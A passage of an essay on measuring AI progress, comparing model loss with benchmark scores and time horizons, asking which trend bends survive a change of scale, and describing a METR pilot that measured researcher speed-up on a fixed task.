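| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so even the models' order by loss doesn't match their order by score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

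In 2026, loss and capability improved together at Anthropic, but not in a fixed proportion. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to the company's best internal model in November, loss fell six times as much and the score rose by 6.9 points.

The date of a bend can also depend on the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Cotra and Denain date the start of its faster fall to February 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the best scores began to rise faster in 2024, when loss was nearly flat. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it measured loss on a small amount of text.

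Inputs can mislead in the same way. According to Kaplan, most of the 2026 models used little compute, so a forecaster who judged Claude by its training compute would have missed most of its progress that year.

### Which bends survive a change of measure

Relabelling the vertical axis doesn't change the dates or the order of the models, so claims that depend only on those still hold. If no new model beats the old ones for two years, progress has stopped on every scale, as long as the tests can still register improvement. If a company once needed nine months to match its rival's best model and now needs three, its lag has shrunk on every scale. Ge and colleagues' implied ceiling of 200 minutes was also wrong on every scale, because models passed it.

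Whether growth is exponential, linear or S-shaped depends on the scale used to measure it, and so does the date of an inflection point. Claims about gradual curvature, whether optimistic or pessimistic, therefore do not carry over from one scale to another. A slowdown in benchmark scores may not appear in time horizons, and steady growth in the capability index is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons measured in minutes.

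Some forecasters assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, so that the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. An infinite 50 percent horizon would mean only that a model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. That would be an extraordinary ability but not an infinite one, because the infinity comes from measuring ability by task length. An infinite population can't be interpreted this way, because population is a count of people.

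Sudden breaks are harder to explain away, because a smooth change of scale leaves a sharp corner in a curve at the same date. A corner can still be misleading if the measuring instrument changes at that date, as Lewis suspects it did in 2024. Many new benchmarks arrived with the first reasoning models, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks also change in kind. The easiest quarter are mostly very short actions, and progress appears to speed up just as models move on to the longer tasks. In both cases, steady improvement could look like an acceleration.

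Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML, a benchmark that did not change, showed no acceleration, which fits the suspicion, but a single test is weak support. Epoch AI found the acceleration in several measures, but these would not confirm it independently if they shared the same flaw. The 2024 speed-up is therefore probable but less certain than the fall in world population growth after the 1960s, which appeared in counts of births and people.

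Researchers can avoid the missing unit by choosing a fixed result and measuring how much work it takes to reach it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task with an easily checked result, so it is weak evidence about research as a whole. But repeating the test with each new model would produce a growth curve based on hours of work, a unit that stays the same from year to year.
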